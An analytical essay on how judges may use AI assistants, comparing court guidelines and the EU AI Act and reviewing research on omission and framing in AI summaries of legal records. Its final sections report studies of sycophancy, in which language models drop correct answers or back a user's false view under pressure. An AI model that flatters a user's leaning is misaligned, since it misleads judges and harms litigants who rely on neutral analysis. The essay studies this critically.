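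Shniger is right about the combined effect of these rules, but some of them are likely to be temporary. Quebec's courts wrote the guidelines when none of them had a secure, approved AI tool, and they plan to revise the guidelines as such tools appear. English judges already have one, Copilot. A secure tool would remove the confidentiality objection in Quebec too, but not the ban on using AI to assess credibility or formulate reasons, which rests on the principle that only judges may judge.

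The two approaches suit different situations. A judge working on a case needs a list of tasks, because nobody can measure the effect of a summary before asking for it. A court that is choosing or evaluating a tool can measure effects, for example by giving judges the same file with and without the tool's summary and comparing their decisions. If the summaries change the decisions, the court would have grounds to move summarizing to a more restricted part of the list.

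In 2023 a labor judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled in favor of an autistic child whose family wanted an exemption from fees for his therapy. The judge asked ChatGPT several legal questions, including whether a claim like this should succeed, and reproduced the answers in his judgment. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no violation of due process because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he used the chatbot. The court held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, and it told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance.

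Under the ruling, much depends on the order of events, which outsiders can rarely verify. A judge who asked the chatbot first and wrote the reasons afterwards could produce an identical judgment. Quebec's worksheet suggests a partial remedy, which is for judges to form their own analysis before consulting the tool and keep a record of it. That still leaves open what the Cartagena judge would have done if ChatGPT had answered that the claim should fail. It is hard to see why he asked if he would have ignored that answer. If he would have reconsidered, the consultation was more than a formality, though reconsidering would still have been his own act.

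### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI products according to their risk and places most duties on their suppliers. Its high-risk category includes any system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Suppliers may sell these systems, but they must manage the risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and make effective human oversight possible.

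Article 6(3) of the Act contains an exception. A system on the high-risk list escapes these duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The article names four situations in which the exception applies:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
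- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exception never covers a system that profiles people. The Act's preamble gives indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparatory work.

Nearly all research into facts and law prepares for a decision, so a supplier could describe almost any research tool for judges as preparatory and claim the exception. Lawyers can read the article in two ways. The more generous reading exempts a tool that performs one of the four kinds of task, without further proof. Under the stricter reading, the supplier must also be able to show that the tool does not materially influence outcomes. The stricter reading fits courts better, since a preparatory summary can still determine the outcome of a close case. But suppliers make the first assessment themselves and have a commercial reason to choose the generous reading, although they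 must document their reasoning.

The classification also depends on the purpose the supplier intends, so it may not apply when a judge pastes a file into a general-purpose chatbot. A court that adapts such a chatbot for legal research could take on the supplier's duties.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that came into force on July 27, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For systems on this list, the new date is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Until then, European judges have to rely mainly on national rules and guidance from their own courts.

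### Three hard requests

An invented case shows how the rules differ in practice. A company dismisses a 58-year-old engineer, who sues for age discrimination. The file is 3,000 pages long, and the judge has an AI assistant.

The judge first asks for a chronology. The English guidance permits this as a form of summary, as long as the judge reads the documents. Under the EU Act, a supplier would have a good argument that a chronology tool does preparatory work, and in Brazil it would probably count as low risk. Quebec's courts are much stricter. They allow a chronology only if the judge has already identified the facts to include, so the assistant may put the events in order but may not choose them.

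Quebec's restriction makes sense if the judge asks for "the key events", because the assistant must then decide which events are relevant. Suppose the engineer complained to the personnel department two days before her dismissal. An assistant that classifies the complaint as routine correspondence could leave it out, and the judge might miss a possible claim of retaliation.

But the judge can avoid much of this danger without finding every event personally. The judge could ask for every dated event in the listed documents, with the page and the person who reported it. If the engineer testified to sending the complaint and the company denies receiving it, the entry should record both statements. A timeline like this is longer and duller, but it leaves the disputed fact for the judge to resolve. Quebec's courts draw a similar distinction. They let a tool assist with descriptive selection, which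 restates what someone said or wrote so that the judge can check it at the source, but not with normative selection, which decides what is relevant or credible. Oddly, they accept a descriptive summary of a document on these terms but require the judge to pick out the events for a chronology beforehand.

**"List every statement that could show discrimination."** To carry out this request, the assistant must decide what might count as evidence of discrimination, which means interpreting the relevance of facts. Section 4.3 therefore rules it out, even though the request looks like a search, much like Judge Rodriguez's example, and Quebec's courts permit judges to use AI to locate information in a specific document. In Brazil, the request comes close to evaluating evidence, which is a high-risk use. A product built for such requests would also clearly fit the EU's description of systems that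 help interpret facts, and its supplier would have difficulty arguing that it is merely preparatory.

The judge could ask instead for every statement about age, retirement or length of service by anyone involved in the dismissal. The judge would then be choosing the criterion, and the assistant would only apply it. But managers who discriminate by age seldom mention it, and this narrower search would probably miss a remark that the team needed "fresh energy" or "digital natives". Shniger's objection to the Quebec rules is strong here. He argues that confining AI to repeating what people said wastes its ability to point out inconsistencies. It would also waste its ability to recognize a coded remark on page 2,140.

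A complete ban seems too strict for this request, because the judge can read and discard any harmless remark the assistant lists. The judge cannot tell from the list, however, whether the assistant missed a damaging one. The broader search is therefore defensible as an addition to the judge's own reading, but a short list must not count as evidence that little discrimination occurred. The judge should also ask for the statements that support the company's explanation, such as complaints about the engineer's work. Otherwise the assistant will have collected the evidence for only one side.

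**A draft after the judge has chosen the outcome.** Finally, the judge decides that the case should go to trial and asks the assistant to write the ruling. Brazil's resolution treats this as low risk if the judge gives the instructions and settles the final text. The Colombian court's reasoning also supports the judge's request, since the decision came before the draft, although the Cartagena judge had already worked out his own justification too. English guidance does not specifically prohibit it but advises against using AI for legal analysis, which makes up most of such a ruling. Quebec's courts prohibit it, because their ban covers any part of the reasons for a decision, even if the judge has already chosen the result. They accept AI text only for the purely descriptive part of a decision, and only after the judge has checked all of it.

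Quebec's position is the most convincing of these if the judge has given the assistant only the result. Judges have long said that some opinions "won't write". They reach a conclusion, find while writing that the reasons do not hold up, and change their minds. A good clerk who got stuck would tell the judge, but a language model will usually produce fluent reasons for either side, so a judge who delegates the writing to one may lose that warning.

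The reasons matter as well as the result, because the losing party needs them to decide whether to appeal and later courts may follow them as precedent. Suppose the judge would send the engineer's case to trial because of the "fresh energy" remark, but the assistant's draft relies on the company's inconsistent explanations for the dismissal. The case goes to trial either way, but the assistant has chosen the legal ground and therefore the rule that later litigants may cite.

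It is different if the judge has also chosen the grounds. A judge who tells the assistant which facts to rely on, which precedents control and why the company's best argument fails has already decided the case, and the assistant only words the decision. Careful judges work with clerks in roughly this way. Quebec's courts would still forbid it, while Brazil's resolution requires only instructions on the preliminary questions and the merits, which a judge could give in a single line. A sensible rule would lie between the two and require the judge to settle the reasons before asking for a draft. The assistant should then report where the record or the precedents do not support those reasons.

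## Summaries of the record: what is kept and what is left out

A summary with no false statements can still mislead a judge by leaving out something that would have changed the decision. Clerks' memos have always carried this risk. Quebec's courts have tried to control it in AI summaries by dividing the work of summarizing between the tool and the judge.

### Descriptive and normative selection

Under section 5.2 of the guidelines that the Cour supérieure du Québec shares with the province's other courts, judges may consider using AI for a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony, a document or a series of events, with no assessment, interpretation or conclusion. A tool may help with descriptive selection (who said or wrote what, and in what order), but only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible, which is normative selection.

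Suppose a witness testifies for two hours about a fight outside a bar. In a summary of her testimony, "She said she left at 11:40 (page 41)" is descriptive, while "Her most important evidence concerned the time she left" is normative because it ranks one part of her testimony above the rest.

Judges who use such a summary must check all of it against the source, and the courts warn that this can cancel out the time the tool saved. These checks also seldom reveal gaps. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, so a factually sound summary can still lack a condition or quantity on which the meaning depends. A judge who reads "the tenant agreed to leave in June" can confirm this in the transcript. If the summary has dropped what the tenant said next, "once I get my deposit back", the judge will notice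 only by reading further.

### Eight facts and two accurate summaries

An invented file shows how far omission alone can go. A delivery company dismisses a driver, who claims that the dismissal was unfair. A tribunal must decide whether the company had a good enough reason and treated him fairly. The record contains eight facts, and nobody disputes any of them:

1. The driver had worked for the company for 11 years.
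2. Last year another driver left a van unlocked and received a written warning.
3. In March the company gave the driver a written warning for lateness.
4. In May the driver texted his manager twice to report that the lock on his van was faulty.
5. The company's rules classify leaving a van unlocked as gross misconduct.
6. On June 4 a thief took goods worth £2,300 from the driver's van, which was unlocked.
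7. On June 5 the driver told his manager that he should have checked the doors.
8. On June 5 the manager dismissed the driver without having anyone inspect the lock.

One assistant gives the judge this summary:

> In March the company gave the driver a written warning for lateness. The company's rules classify leaving a van unlocked as gross misconduct. On June 4 a thief took goods worth £2,300 from the driver's unlocked van. On June 5 the driver told his manager that he should have checked the doors.

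Another assistant, working from the same file, produces this:

> Last year another driver left a van unlocked and received a written warning. In May the driver texted his manager twice to report that his van's lock was faulty. On June 4 a thief took goods worth £2,300 from the driver's unlocked van. On June 5 the manager dismissed the driver without having anyone inspect the lock.

A judge would probably think the dismissal was fair after reading only the first summary, but hasty and inconsistent with how the company had treated someone else after reading only the second. Both summaries copy sentences from the list in order, so the difference comes entirely from selection and not from framing, which is influence through wording, order or emphasis.

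Both summaries would also pass a source check, because every sentence restates something in the record and the judge could trace it to a page. Taken individually, the sentences even meet the Quebec definition of descriptive selection. The normative choice lies in what the summaries omit, which a judge can't see without knowing the file. Ordering two summaries and comparing them would reveal most of the omissions here, but not the driver's 11 years of service, which neither assistant mentioned.

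### Whether a summary can be purely descriptive

The driver's file suggests an objection to the whole idea of a strictly descriptive summary:

1. A summary is shorter than its source.
2. Shortening a text requires choosing what matters enough to keep.
3. Choosing what matters is normative selection.
4. Therefore every summary involves normative selection, and a tool that obeyed section 5.2 could not summarize anything.

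Some ways of shortening a transcript require very little choice. A tool can cut false starts, questions that the lawyers withdrew, and answers that the witness repeated word for word. Merging similar answers takes care, since "I locked it" and "I think I locked it" are different evidence. Cuts like these could shorten a rambling transcript considerably, but they would hardly ever reduce 200 pages to two.

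Choosing what matters is probably not always normative in the courts' sense, because the main points of a document can differ from the points that matter in a case. A librarian who writes an abstract of a medical article picks out its main points without taking a position on a lawsuit in which somebody later cites it. A tool could likewise summarize a witness statement by reporting whatever the witness dwelt on. Quebec's courts probably have something close to this in mind, and it makes the idea of a descriptive summary coherent.

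The writer of a document decides what it emphasizes, and in a lawsuit the writer is often a party or a party's lawyer. Suppose the manager's statement has eleven pages on thefts from vans and one line on the driver's text messages. A summary that kept those proportions would describe the statement fairly but leave out the texts. The tool would have passed on the manager's judgment about what matters without making one of its own.

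The objection is therefore weak against a summary of one document, because the judge knows who wrote the document and can allow for that. It largely succeeds against a summary of a whole file, because the tool also has to decide how much space to give each document, and no way of deciding that is neutral between the parties.

### What language models leave out

When summarizing long legal files, language models leave out more than they invent. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 civil rights lawsuits, most of them filed in 2025, with files of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. A legal expert had already written a summary of each lawsuit for a public website. Writing one takes one to four hours. Another AI model compared the models' summaries with the experts' on a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought.

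Of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its summaries contained 55.3% of the checklist information in the experts' summaries (its recall), and 66.6% of the checklist information it gave matched theirs (its precision). Some of the unmatched third was correct, because the scoring also penalized true details that the expert had left out. Ten of the models scored at least ten points higher on precision than on recall. The instructions defined every item on the checklist, so the task was clear.

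The models handled simple items such as filing dates well. They were worst at information that comes up in few cases, such as settlements and related lawsuits, which a judge may badly need to know about. They also did worse on longer files. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined checklist score was about 10% lower on the longest files than on the shortest. Some other models could not take in the longest files, so the researchers cut off the ends of the documents, which caused some of those models' omissions. All 12 models are now at least a year old and newer ones are more capable, so the percentages are probably too pessimistic for a tool a court would buy today.

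Language models also leave out key arguments when they summarize court opinions. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) cites recent work in which these gaps could be even larger than the models' problems with accuracy. It attributes the difficulty to important arguments being scattered through thousands of tokens of other text. *ARC* (2025) found that models summarizing long Canadian decisions favored arguments near the beginning and the end over those in the middle, while the reference summaries followed no fixed pattern. In medicine, *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) reports that evaluations now find omission to be the most common failure when language models summarize patients' records.

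None of these error rates measures which party an omission hurts. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), a study of summaries written for one side's lawyer, has raters judge coverage and favorability separately. Courts evaluating a tool would need both measures. A model that tends to omit the middle of a document does not inherently favor employers or employees. Its omissions might balance out over thousands of cases, but in any one case it could omit the only page that helps the driver.

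### A judge's staff against an AI tool

Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas federal judge, compared his staff with an AI tool on the record of *La Union Del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a trial over a state election law. The record included testimony from about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) describes loading this material into Merlin, a document search product that uses retrieval, and asking his clerks and interns to summarize parts of the testimony and track their time.

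By a common estimate, an experienced lawyer or paralegal needs an hour to summarize 25 pages of testimony. At that speed, the trial transcript alone would take 200 hours. Rodriguez reports that his staff took "much longer", which he attributes to their wish to be exacting. Merlin answered within seconds. He gives no exact times for the staff, but Merlin was far faster by any plausible estimate.

The quality of the work is harder to compare because the tasks were different. Rodriguez prints two summaries of testimony about curbside voting, which lets people vote from their cars if they cannot enter a polling place without help or risk to their health. The intern had to work from one witness's testimony on one day of the trial, while Merlin could search everything and drew on several witnesses.

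The intern reported that curbside voting can take more than 45 minutes and that a private helper must sign an oath under the law the plaintiffs were challenging. Merlin's much longer answer leaves out both points. Merlin reported instead that curbside voting is available at every polling place in Texas, that Harris County trains all its election workers to provide it, and that it is about as secure as voting indoors. Merlin's answer would give a judge the impression that curbside voting is easier than the intern's answer suggests.

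The intern's pages were in the collection that Merlin searched, but Merlin cited none of them. A retrieval system can leave out a passage because the search didn't find it or because the model received it and didn't use it, and a reader can't tell from the summary which happened.

Rodriguez judged the intern's version "a bit more focused" and said it would have been more useful for copying into an opinion. He used Merlin's version as a starting point for finding evidence, and when a passage seemed thin, his staff clicked through to the transcript. This is sensible, because a judge who will search the record anyway loses little if the starting point is incomplete. But clicking through only gives more detail on what the summary already mentions, and nothing in Merlin's answer would have led his staff to the 45-minute wait.

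Rodriguez also asked the tool to draft an opinion on one of the claims. It first wrote 1,685 summaries covering all the uploaded documents, then used them to compose a 12-page answer, of which only two or three pages were relevant. Summarizing in two stages leaves out more, because the final answer can't include a detail that the first summaries dropped.

The draft also applied the plaintiffs' proposed legal test. Rodriguez suspects it did so simply because they had filed more briefs than the defendants, but he can't be sure, and he had chosen the same test himself. If he is right, a party could gain influence over an AI summary just by filing more briefs. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old.

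### Templates, indexes and the judge's criteria

Defenders of descriptive summaries can reply that someone other than the tool can make the normative choices, for example by setting a fixed template. A court could require every summary in a dismissal case to cover length of service, earlier warnings, the reason for the dismissal, the employer's investigation and the employee's explanation. Choosing these headings is still normative, but the court does it openly, before it knows the parties, and applies the same headings to everyone. A template also makes some omissions visible. If the assistant finds nothing about an investigation, it has to write "nothing found", and the judge can check.

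Templates miss facts their designers didn't expect. The headings above, for example, have no obvious place for the fact that the other driver kept his job. Dou and colleagues found the same problem with their 26-item checklist, which experts had designed for legal summaries. In 78% of cases, the human summary contained facts that fit none of the items, with an average of 6.8 such facts taking up about a tenth of the text. Unusual facts are often what make a case difficult, so templates work best for routine disputes.

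An exhaustive index avoids more of the problem. It extends the full timeline suggested for the engineer's case to every document and statement in the file, and the judge picks out what matters. Models seem better at this than at writing summaries. When Dou and colleagues had models go through the files piece by piece and extract the checklist items, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the leading models' summaries. The test used a fixed list, so it doesn't prove that a model could index everything. But it suggests that much of the information goes missing when the model has to compress a long file in one go.

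An index answers the objection almost completely because it is hardly a summary, but it can be long. It would have only eight lines in the driver's case, but for the Texas trial it could run to hundreds of pages, and the judge would have to do most of the work that a summary is supposed to save.

In the remaining approach, the judge sets the criteria for the particular case, and the assistant collects whatever meets them. This fits section 5.2 best, since the judge makes the normative selection. Rodriguez's second attempt at a draft shows how much this can help. He asked for findings of fact only, named the parties and the provision, and listed the topics to cover. The second draft replaced the first's vague remarks with specific examples, such as one organization that had canceled its candidate forums and another that had cut back its canvassing and turned to texts, letters and phone calls.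 Rodriguez called the results "impressive".

Rodriguez could write such good instructions because he had already heard the trial and published his ruling on these claims. He said he had to "bake some judgments and assumptions" into the request. A judge opening an unfamiliar file hasn't formed those judgments yet. In the driver's case, the obvious request, for everything about the lock, would find the text messages and the missing inspection but not the colleague who got a warning. A judge's criteria can also be one-sided. Rodriguez asked how the law had limited the groups' outreach but did not ask for evidence that they had carried on as before.

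Judges can reduce this risk by asking the assistant to list the documents and pages it did not use. A line such as "not used: disciplinary file of another driver, pages 88–94" takes a few seconds to read and would give the judge a chance to notice what the criteria had missed. The list works well for separate documents but less well for a single sentence in a long transcript, because the assistant would count the page as used.

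### Pointing out inconsistencies

Shniger complains that the Quebec rules waste AI's ability to point out inconsistencies. This is also an objection to the distinction between descriptive and normative selection, which he told Canadian Lawyer is unworkable. A model can compare page 60 of a record with page 4,100 without the fatigue that would hinder most people.

The optional Quebec worksheet recommends against using AI to assess consistency, but the guidelines themselves mention credibility and disputed facts, not consistency. The difference is important because simple logic is often enough to tell whether two statements can both be true, but deciding which to believe requires judging credibility.

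Suppose the driver's manager testifies that he first heard about the faulty lock after the theft. An assistant could report that statement beside the two text messages from May, with a page number for each. Both entries are purely descriptive, and the judge would still have to decide whether the manager lied, forgot or never opened the messages. Shniger is right about examples like this, because preventing the comparison would not protect anyone's right to the judge's own judgment and might leave the tribunal with a false picture of what the manager knew.

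His case is weaker when the conflict depends on interpretation. If the driver says at the hearing that he "locked up as usual", this may or may not contradict his earlier remark that he should have checked the doors. An assistant that calls it a contradiction has already taken a position on what he meant. The assistant also still has to choose which conflicts to report, because any long transcript contains hundreds of trivial ones over times and dates. If it reports five of the driver's and none of the manager's, it makes the driver look unreliable, even if all five are real.

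A better rule would let judges name a subject and ask for conflicting statements on it from every witness, with both passages quoted. The assistant would not rank the conflicts or suggest who was telling the truth. As with the search for discriminatory remarks, an empty list would be little evidence that the record contains none.

### Highlighting instead of summarizing

An assistant can also highlight the passages it identifies as important and leave the rest of the text in place. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, a Harvard discussion paper, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) compared highlighting with summarizing. They recruited 206 students from nine American law schools between January and April 2022 and randomly assigned each to receive no AI help, a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, or both. Every student read the same three complaints, answered factual questions about them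 and rated whether the plaintiff should win.

The highlighting came from the same model as the summaries. Blue shading marked the words that had most influenced the model's sentence, with darker blue for more influence. Students who had only the highlighting finished in an average of 941 seconds, 29.7% less than the 1,338 seconds for those without AI. The summary alone saved no time. Students who had both were faster than those without AI but slower than those with only the highlighting, although the evidence for that last difference is weak.

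Accuracy hardly varied, from 85.4% to 87.7% across the four groups, and neither kind of help detectably changed the students' opinions about who should win. The experiment could not really test whether AI summaries sway legal readers, because each summary was a single sentence and the full complaint stayed on the screen beside it. One summary stated that the defendants had broken a company's operating agreement by taking out a mortgage and admitting new members without consent. Two lawyers had also rated 58 of 100 summaries ready to publish, and Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints from that group. A judge who reads a two-page summary instead of 200 pages depends on it far more than these students did.

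The finding about highlighting is more useful, although the study tested students and used an old model. Thomson Reuters supplied the tool and employed two of the four researchers, but ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, paid for the study under a contract that guaranteed academic freedom. In a related study with the same participants, highlighting did not change how the students divided their time between the parts of a complaint. They apparently read faster without skipping text the model had not highlighted.

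A reader's confidence is poor evidence that a summary includes everything important. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people without legal training a tool that explained court judgments and linked each explanation to the original passage. The readers worked faster than with an ordinary PDF and felt that they understood the decision better, but their scores on a comprehension test did not reliably differ. With so few readers, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

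Highlighting is also a selection. A judge under pressure might read only the dark blue parts of a 3,000-page file, which would in effect omit the unmarked text. The students had a reason to read more widely, because they had to answer detailed questions. But the judge, not the model, would at least be the one choosing what to skip. In the driver's file, the two text messages would still be on the page even if the model shaded only the company's best points.

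## Framing: wording, order and the judge's own question

A summary can contain every important fact and still favor one party through framing, meaning its wording, order, length or emphasis. Suppose the engineer suing for age discrimination testifies, "I left the meeting ten minutes before the end, after my manager refused to answer my question." An assistant could report this testimony in at least eight ways.

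| Form | Better for the company | Better for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | She walked out ten minutes before the end, after her manager refused to answer her question. | She left ten minutes early, after her manager refused to answer her question. |
| Order | She left ten minutes before the end. Her manager had refused to answer her question. | Her manager refused to answer her question. She left ten minutes before the end. |
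| Length | She left ten minutes before the end, so she did not stay for the whole meeting and missed the last part of it. Her manager had refused to answer her question. | She asked her manager a question and got no answer, because he refused to give one. She left ten minutes before the end. |
| Emphasis | The original sentence under the heading "Early departure" | The original sentence under the heading "Manager's refusal to answer" |

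All eight versions report that she left, that ten minutes remained and that her manager had refused to answer her. If the assistant left out the refusal, that would be an omission, not a difference in framing. "Walked out" is close to being more than a difference in framing because it suggests a protest, and it would be wrong if she left quietly to catch a train.

A rule that the assistant must quote witnesses would prevent it from changing their words, but it could still choose which quotation comes first, how much space each one gets and what heading it appears under.

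### Experiments with judges

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges, who handle much of the pretrial work in federal courts. In the framing scenario, a copyright case was about to go to trial. The plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning $200,000, and a trial would cost each side $50,000 in lawyers' fees. Half the judges considered whether the plaintiff should accept $60,000 to settle. The other half considered whether the defendant should pay $140,000. The average results of going to trial were:

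*plaintiff's gain = 0.5 × $200,000 − $50,000 = $50,000*

*defendant's cost = 0.5 × $200,000 + $50,000 = $150,000*

*Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) reports that judges were more inclined to recommend settling to the plaintiff, who stood to gain money, than to the defendant, who faced a sure loss. Yet settling was $10,000 better than a trial for either side. The effect was smaller among the judges than among other people who had considered similar problems.

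The scenario changed the party as well as the frame, so the judges may have advised defendants to fight for some reason other than the frame. In *Decision making in civil disputes*, Gilliland and Dunn (2008) tested all four combinations of party and frame on people who played litigants. Those with a positive frame were more willing to settle, whichever side they were on. This supports the framing explanation, although the participants were not judges.

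Advising on a settlement is also different from ruling on a case. Rachlinski and Wistrich therefore ran eight more experiments with a total of 1,186 judges at educational conferences. In one, a company had promised a consultant a "fair salary". Half of the 40 California judges read that it cut his pay by 7% when there was no inflation, and the other half read that it raised his pay by 5% when inflation was 12%. Either way, his salary bought 6 or 7% less than before. Nine of the 20 who read about the cut ruled it unfair, but none of those who read about the raise did.

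In another experiment, judges decided how much to award against a contractor who abandoned a flooring job. The average award was $8,000 when the contractor quit to avoid losing $1,000, and $10,400 when the contractor quit to earn an extra $1,000 elsewhere. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the reason for quitting made no difference. Rachlinski and Wistrich add that contract law is sometimes more lenient toward people who escape a loss, which may have influenced the judges.

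Neither experiment isolates framing as defined here, because the rate of inflation and the contractor's motive are facts. An earlier test with 38 administrative law judges in New York City came closer. Among judges asked about a landlord's $50 surcharge for paying rent by credit card, 47% thought it unfair. Among those asked about a $50 discount for paying cash, 5% objected. The effect was large, but the group was small and the question was about fairness, not law.

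The later experiments support the original finding, but Rachlinski and Wistrich, who had worked on the 2001 study, ran these too. The judges answered short questionnaires and heard no lawyers. Rachlinski and Wistrich also cite reviews of general research on framing that found small to moderate effects on average. Framing probably affects judges, but these experiments can't show how often it changes the result of a real case.

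The 2001 study produced clearer numbers for anchoring, in which a first figure, draft or conclusion pulls later judgments toward it. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie illustrate it by asking whether the average law review article in 2012 had more or fewer than 11,432,839 words. Nobody would believe that figure, but it is still likely to affect the reader's estimate.

*Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) describes the anchoring scenario, in which a delivery truck with faulty brakes had left an electrician unable to use his legs. One group of 66 judges awarded him an average of $1,249,000. Another 50 judges first had to rule on the defendant company's argument that the case did not meet the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. Nearly all of them correctly rejected the argument, but this group's average award was $882,000, or 29% less.

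A high figure can influence judges too. In a later experiment, judges set damages for a teacher who had lost an arm. Those who knew only that he had wanted a lot of money in settlement talks awarded an average of $808,000, while those who knew that his lawyer had demanded $10 million awarded an average of $2,210,000. The median rose much less, from $700,000 to $1 million, so a few very large awards account for much of the difference in the averages.

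An assistant that opens a note on damages with one party's figure could influence the award in the same way. Adding the other party's figure may not help. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the same three researchers wrote that offering a competing figure is ineffective because people tend to focus on one of the available figures. They consider official guidelines and reasonable figures more promising. An assistant might therefore do better to start with the range of awards in similar cases, if it chooses the cases well.

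### Changes of tone in AI summaries

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often language models change the tone of what they summarize. They labeled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counted the summaries whose label differed from the source's. Across the models they tested, the tone changed in 26.42% of cases, and the summary gave extra weight to the early part of the text in 10.12%.

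*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, breaks the changes down by direction for four models. Most changes were to or from neutral. In summaries of news interviews, the models most often made negative material neutral (9–13% of summaries) or neutral material negative (7–9%). Reversals between positive and negative occurred in less than 1% of the news summaries and at most 4% of the product review summaries.

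Some of these changes are not faults. One reviewer called a tablet "fun" and "useful", complained about its storage and decided to return it. GPT-3.5's summary kept some of the praise but gave most of its space to the complaints and the return, and the label changed from neutral to negative. The summary arguably made the reviewer's conclusion clearer, but it also left out the remark that the tablet was useful for the price, so the change of tone came partly from omission. The 26% figure therefore includes the effects of framing, omission and labelling errors.

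To test whether such changes affect readers, the researchers gave 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of over 60%. The result shows that a reversed tone can change many decisions, but the researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes of tone, which are rare. The test doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary summary, and deciding whether to buy headphones is very different from deciding a lawsuit.

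The far more capable model a court would buy today would not necessarily frame less than the models in this study, which were mostly small or old. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude, framed news summaries more often than small ones, whose writing was often too poor to convey a frame. Human-written summaries also contained framing.

Consistently mild wording can also favor one side. *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, especially for badly rated hotels, and made the hotels seem more alike. An assistant that did the same would describe everyone's conduct too mildly, which would help whichever party behaved worse.

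Telling a model to be neutral may not be enough. Alessa and colleagues instructed one model, Llama-3-8B, to summarize without bias and not to alter the tone. The rate of framing changes fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for news interviews but rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for product reviews. Reducing the probability of negative words lowered the rate for reviews slightly, to 13.6%, but the summaries then drew much more heavily on the beginning of the text.

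Knowing the subject may not protect the reader either. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) collected 2,400 judgments of whether differently framed claims were accurate. Framing affected how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones. The effect on false claims appeared among people who said they knew the topic well, but not among those who said they didn't. If judges are similar, long experience with employment cases would not protect them from a misleading note about such a case.

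### How the judge's question shapes the answer

A judge can also introduce the framing. In the case of the driver who lost his job after a theft from his unlocked van, the judge might ask any of these questions:

- "Why was the dismissal unfair?"
- "Was the dismissal unfair?"
- "What in the record bears on whether the dismissal was fair?"

Asking why a dismissal was unfair presumes that it was. An assistant that replies with five reasons has done what the judge asked, and all five may be sound. But it is a problem if the judge later treats the reply as evidence that the dismissal was unfair, because the question did not ask for the company's side.

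People often ask AI systems leading questions. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations, found that many users asked whether a particular drug would work for their condition instead of which drug would be best. According to the study, this does no harm if the drug happens to be suitable. A judge's hunch is often right too, so a judge could ask leading questions for years without noticing a problem.

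A one-sided question is different from sycophancy, which *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines strictly as agreeing with a claim that the model knows to be false. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly even when the options were reordered. When the user then stated a wrong opinion, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, abandoned its correct answer on 32.8% of the questions. When the user objected without giving a reason, the rate was 38.6% for Llama, 10.7% for a Mistral model and 0.8% for one from Google, so a court can't infer one product's behavior from another's.

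The instructions given to the model can matter even more. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether a model would agree with opposite positions on the same topic. The model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt presented the exchange as a chat with a casual friend. It agreed 5% of the time with a neutral prompt and 2% with a prompt that asked for an expert's honest assessment. The test covered only one model, but the result is encouraging for courts because they can choose a tool's standing instructions.

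Judges can also word their questions more neutrally. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites research in which models were more sycophantic when users stated a view than when they asked a question, and more so again when users expressed conviction. On that evidence, "The dismissal was plainly unfair, wasn't it?" is a worse prompt than "Was the dismissal unfair?" The tendency isn't universal, since the same paper cites another study in which models that had to agree or disagree leaned toward "no".

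These tests mostly use questions with a known answer, whereas a judge often asks about points on which competent lawyers disagree. *DLawBench* (2026) is closer to legal work. It has models advise a client over several turns and compares their advice with the court record. Some models started from the client's account without checking whether it was true and then used real legal knowledge to support it, producing what *DLawBench* calls "professionally packaged error".

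If a judge reveals a leaning, the assistant could return it as a well-organized argument with citations. The judge might then treat that argument as a second opinion, although it only restates the judge's own view. The judge can reduce this risk by asking for the best case on each side in separate requests that don't mention that view.

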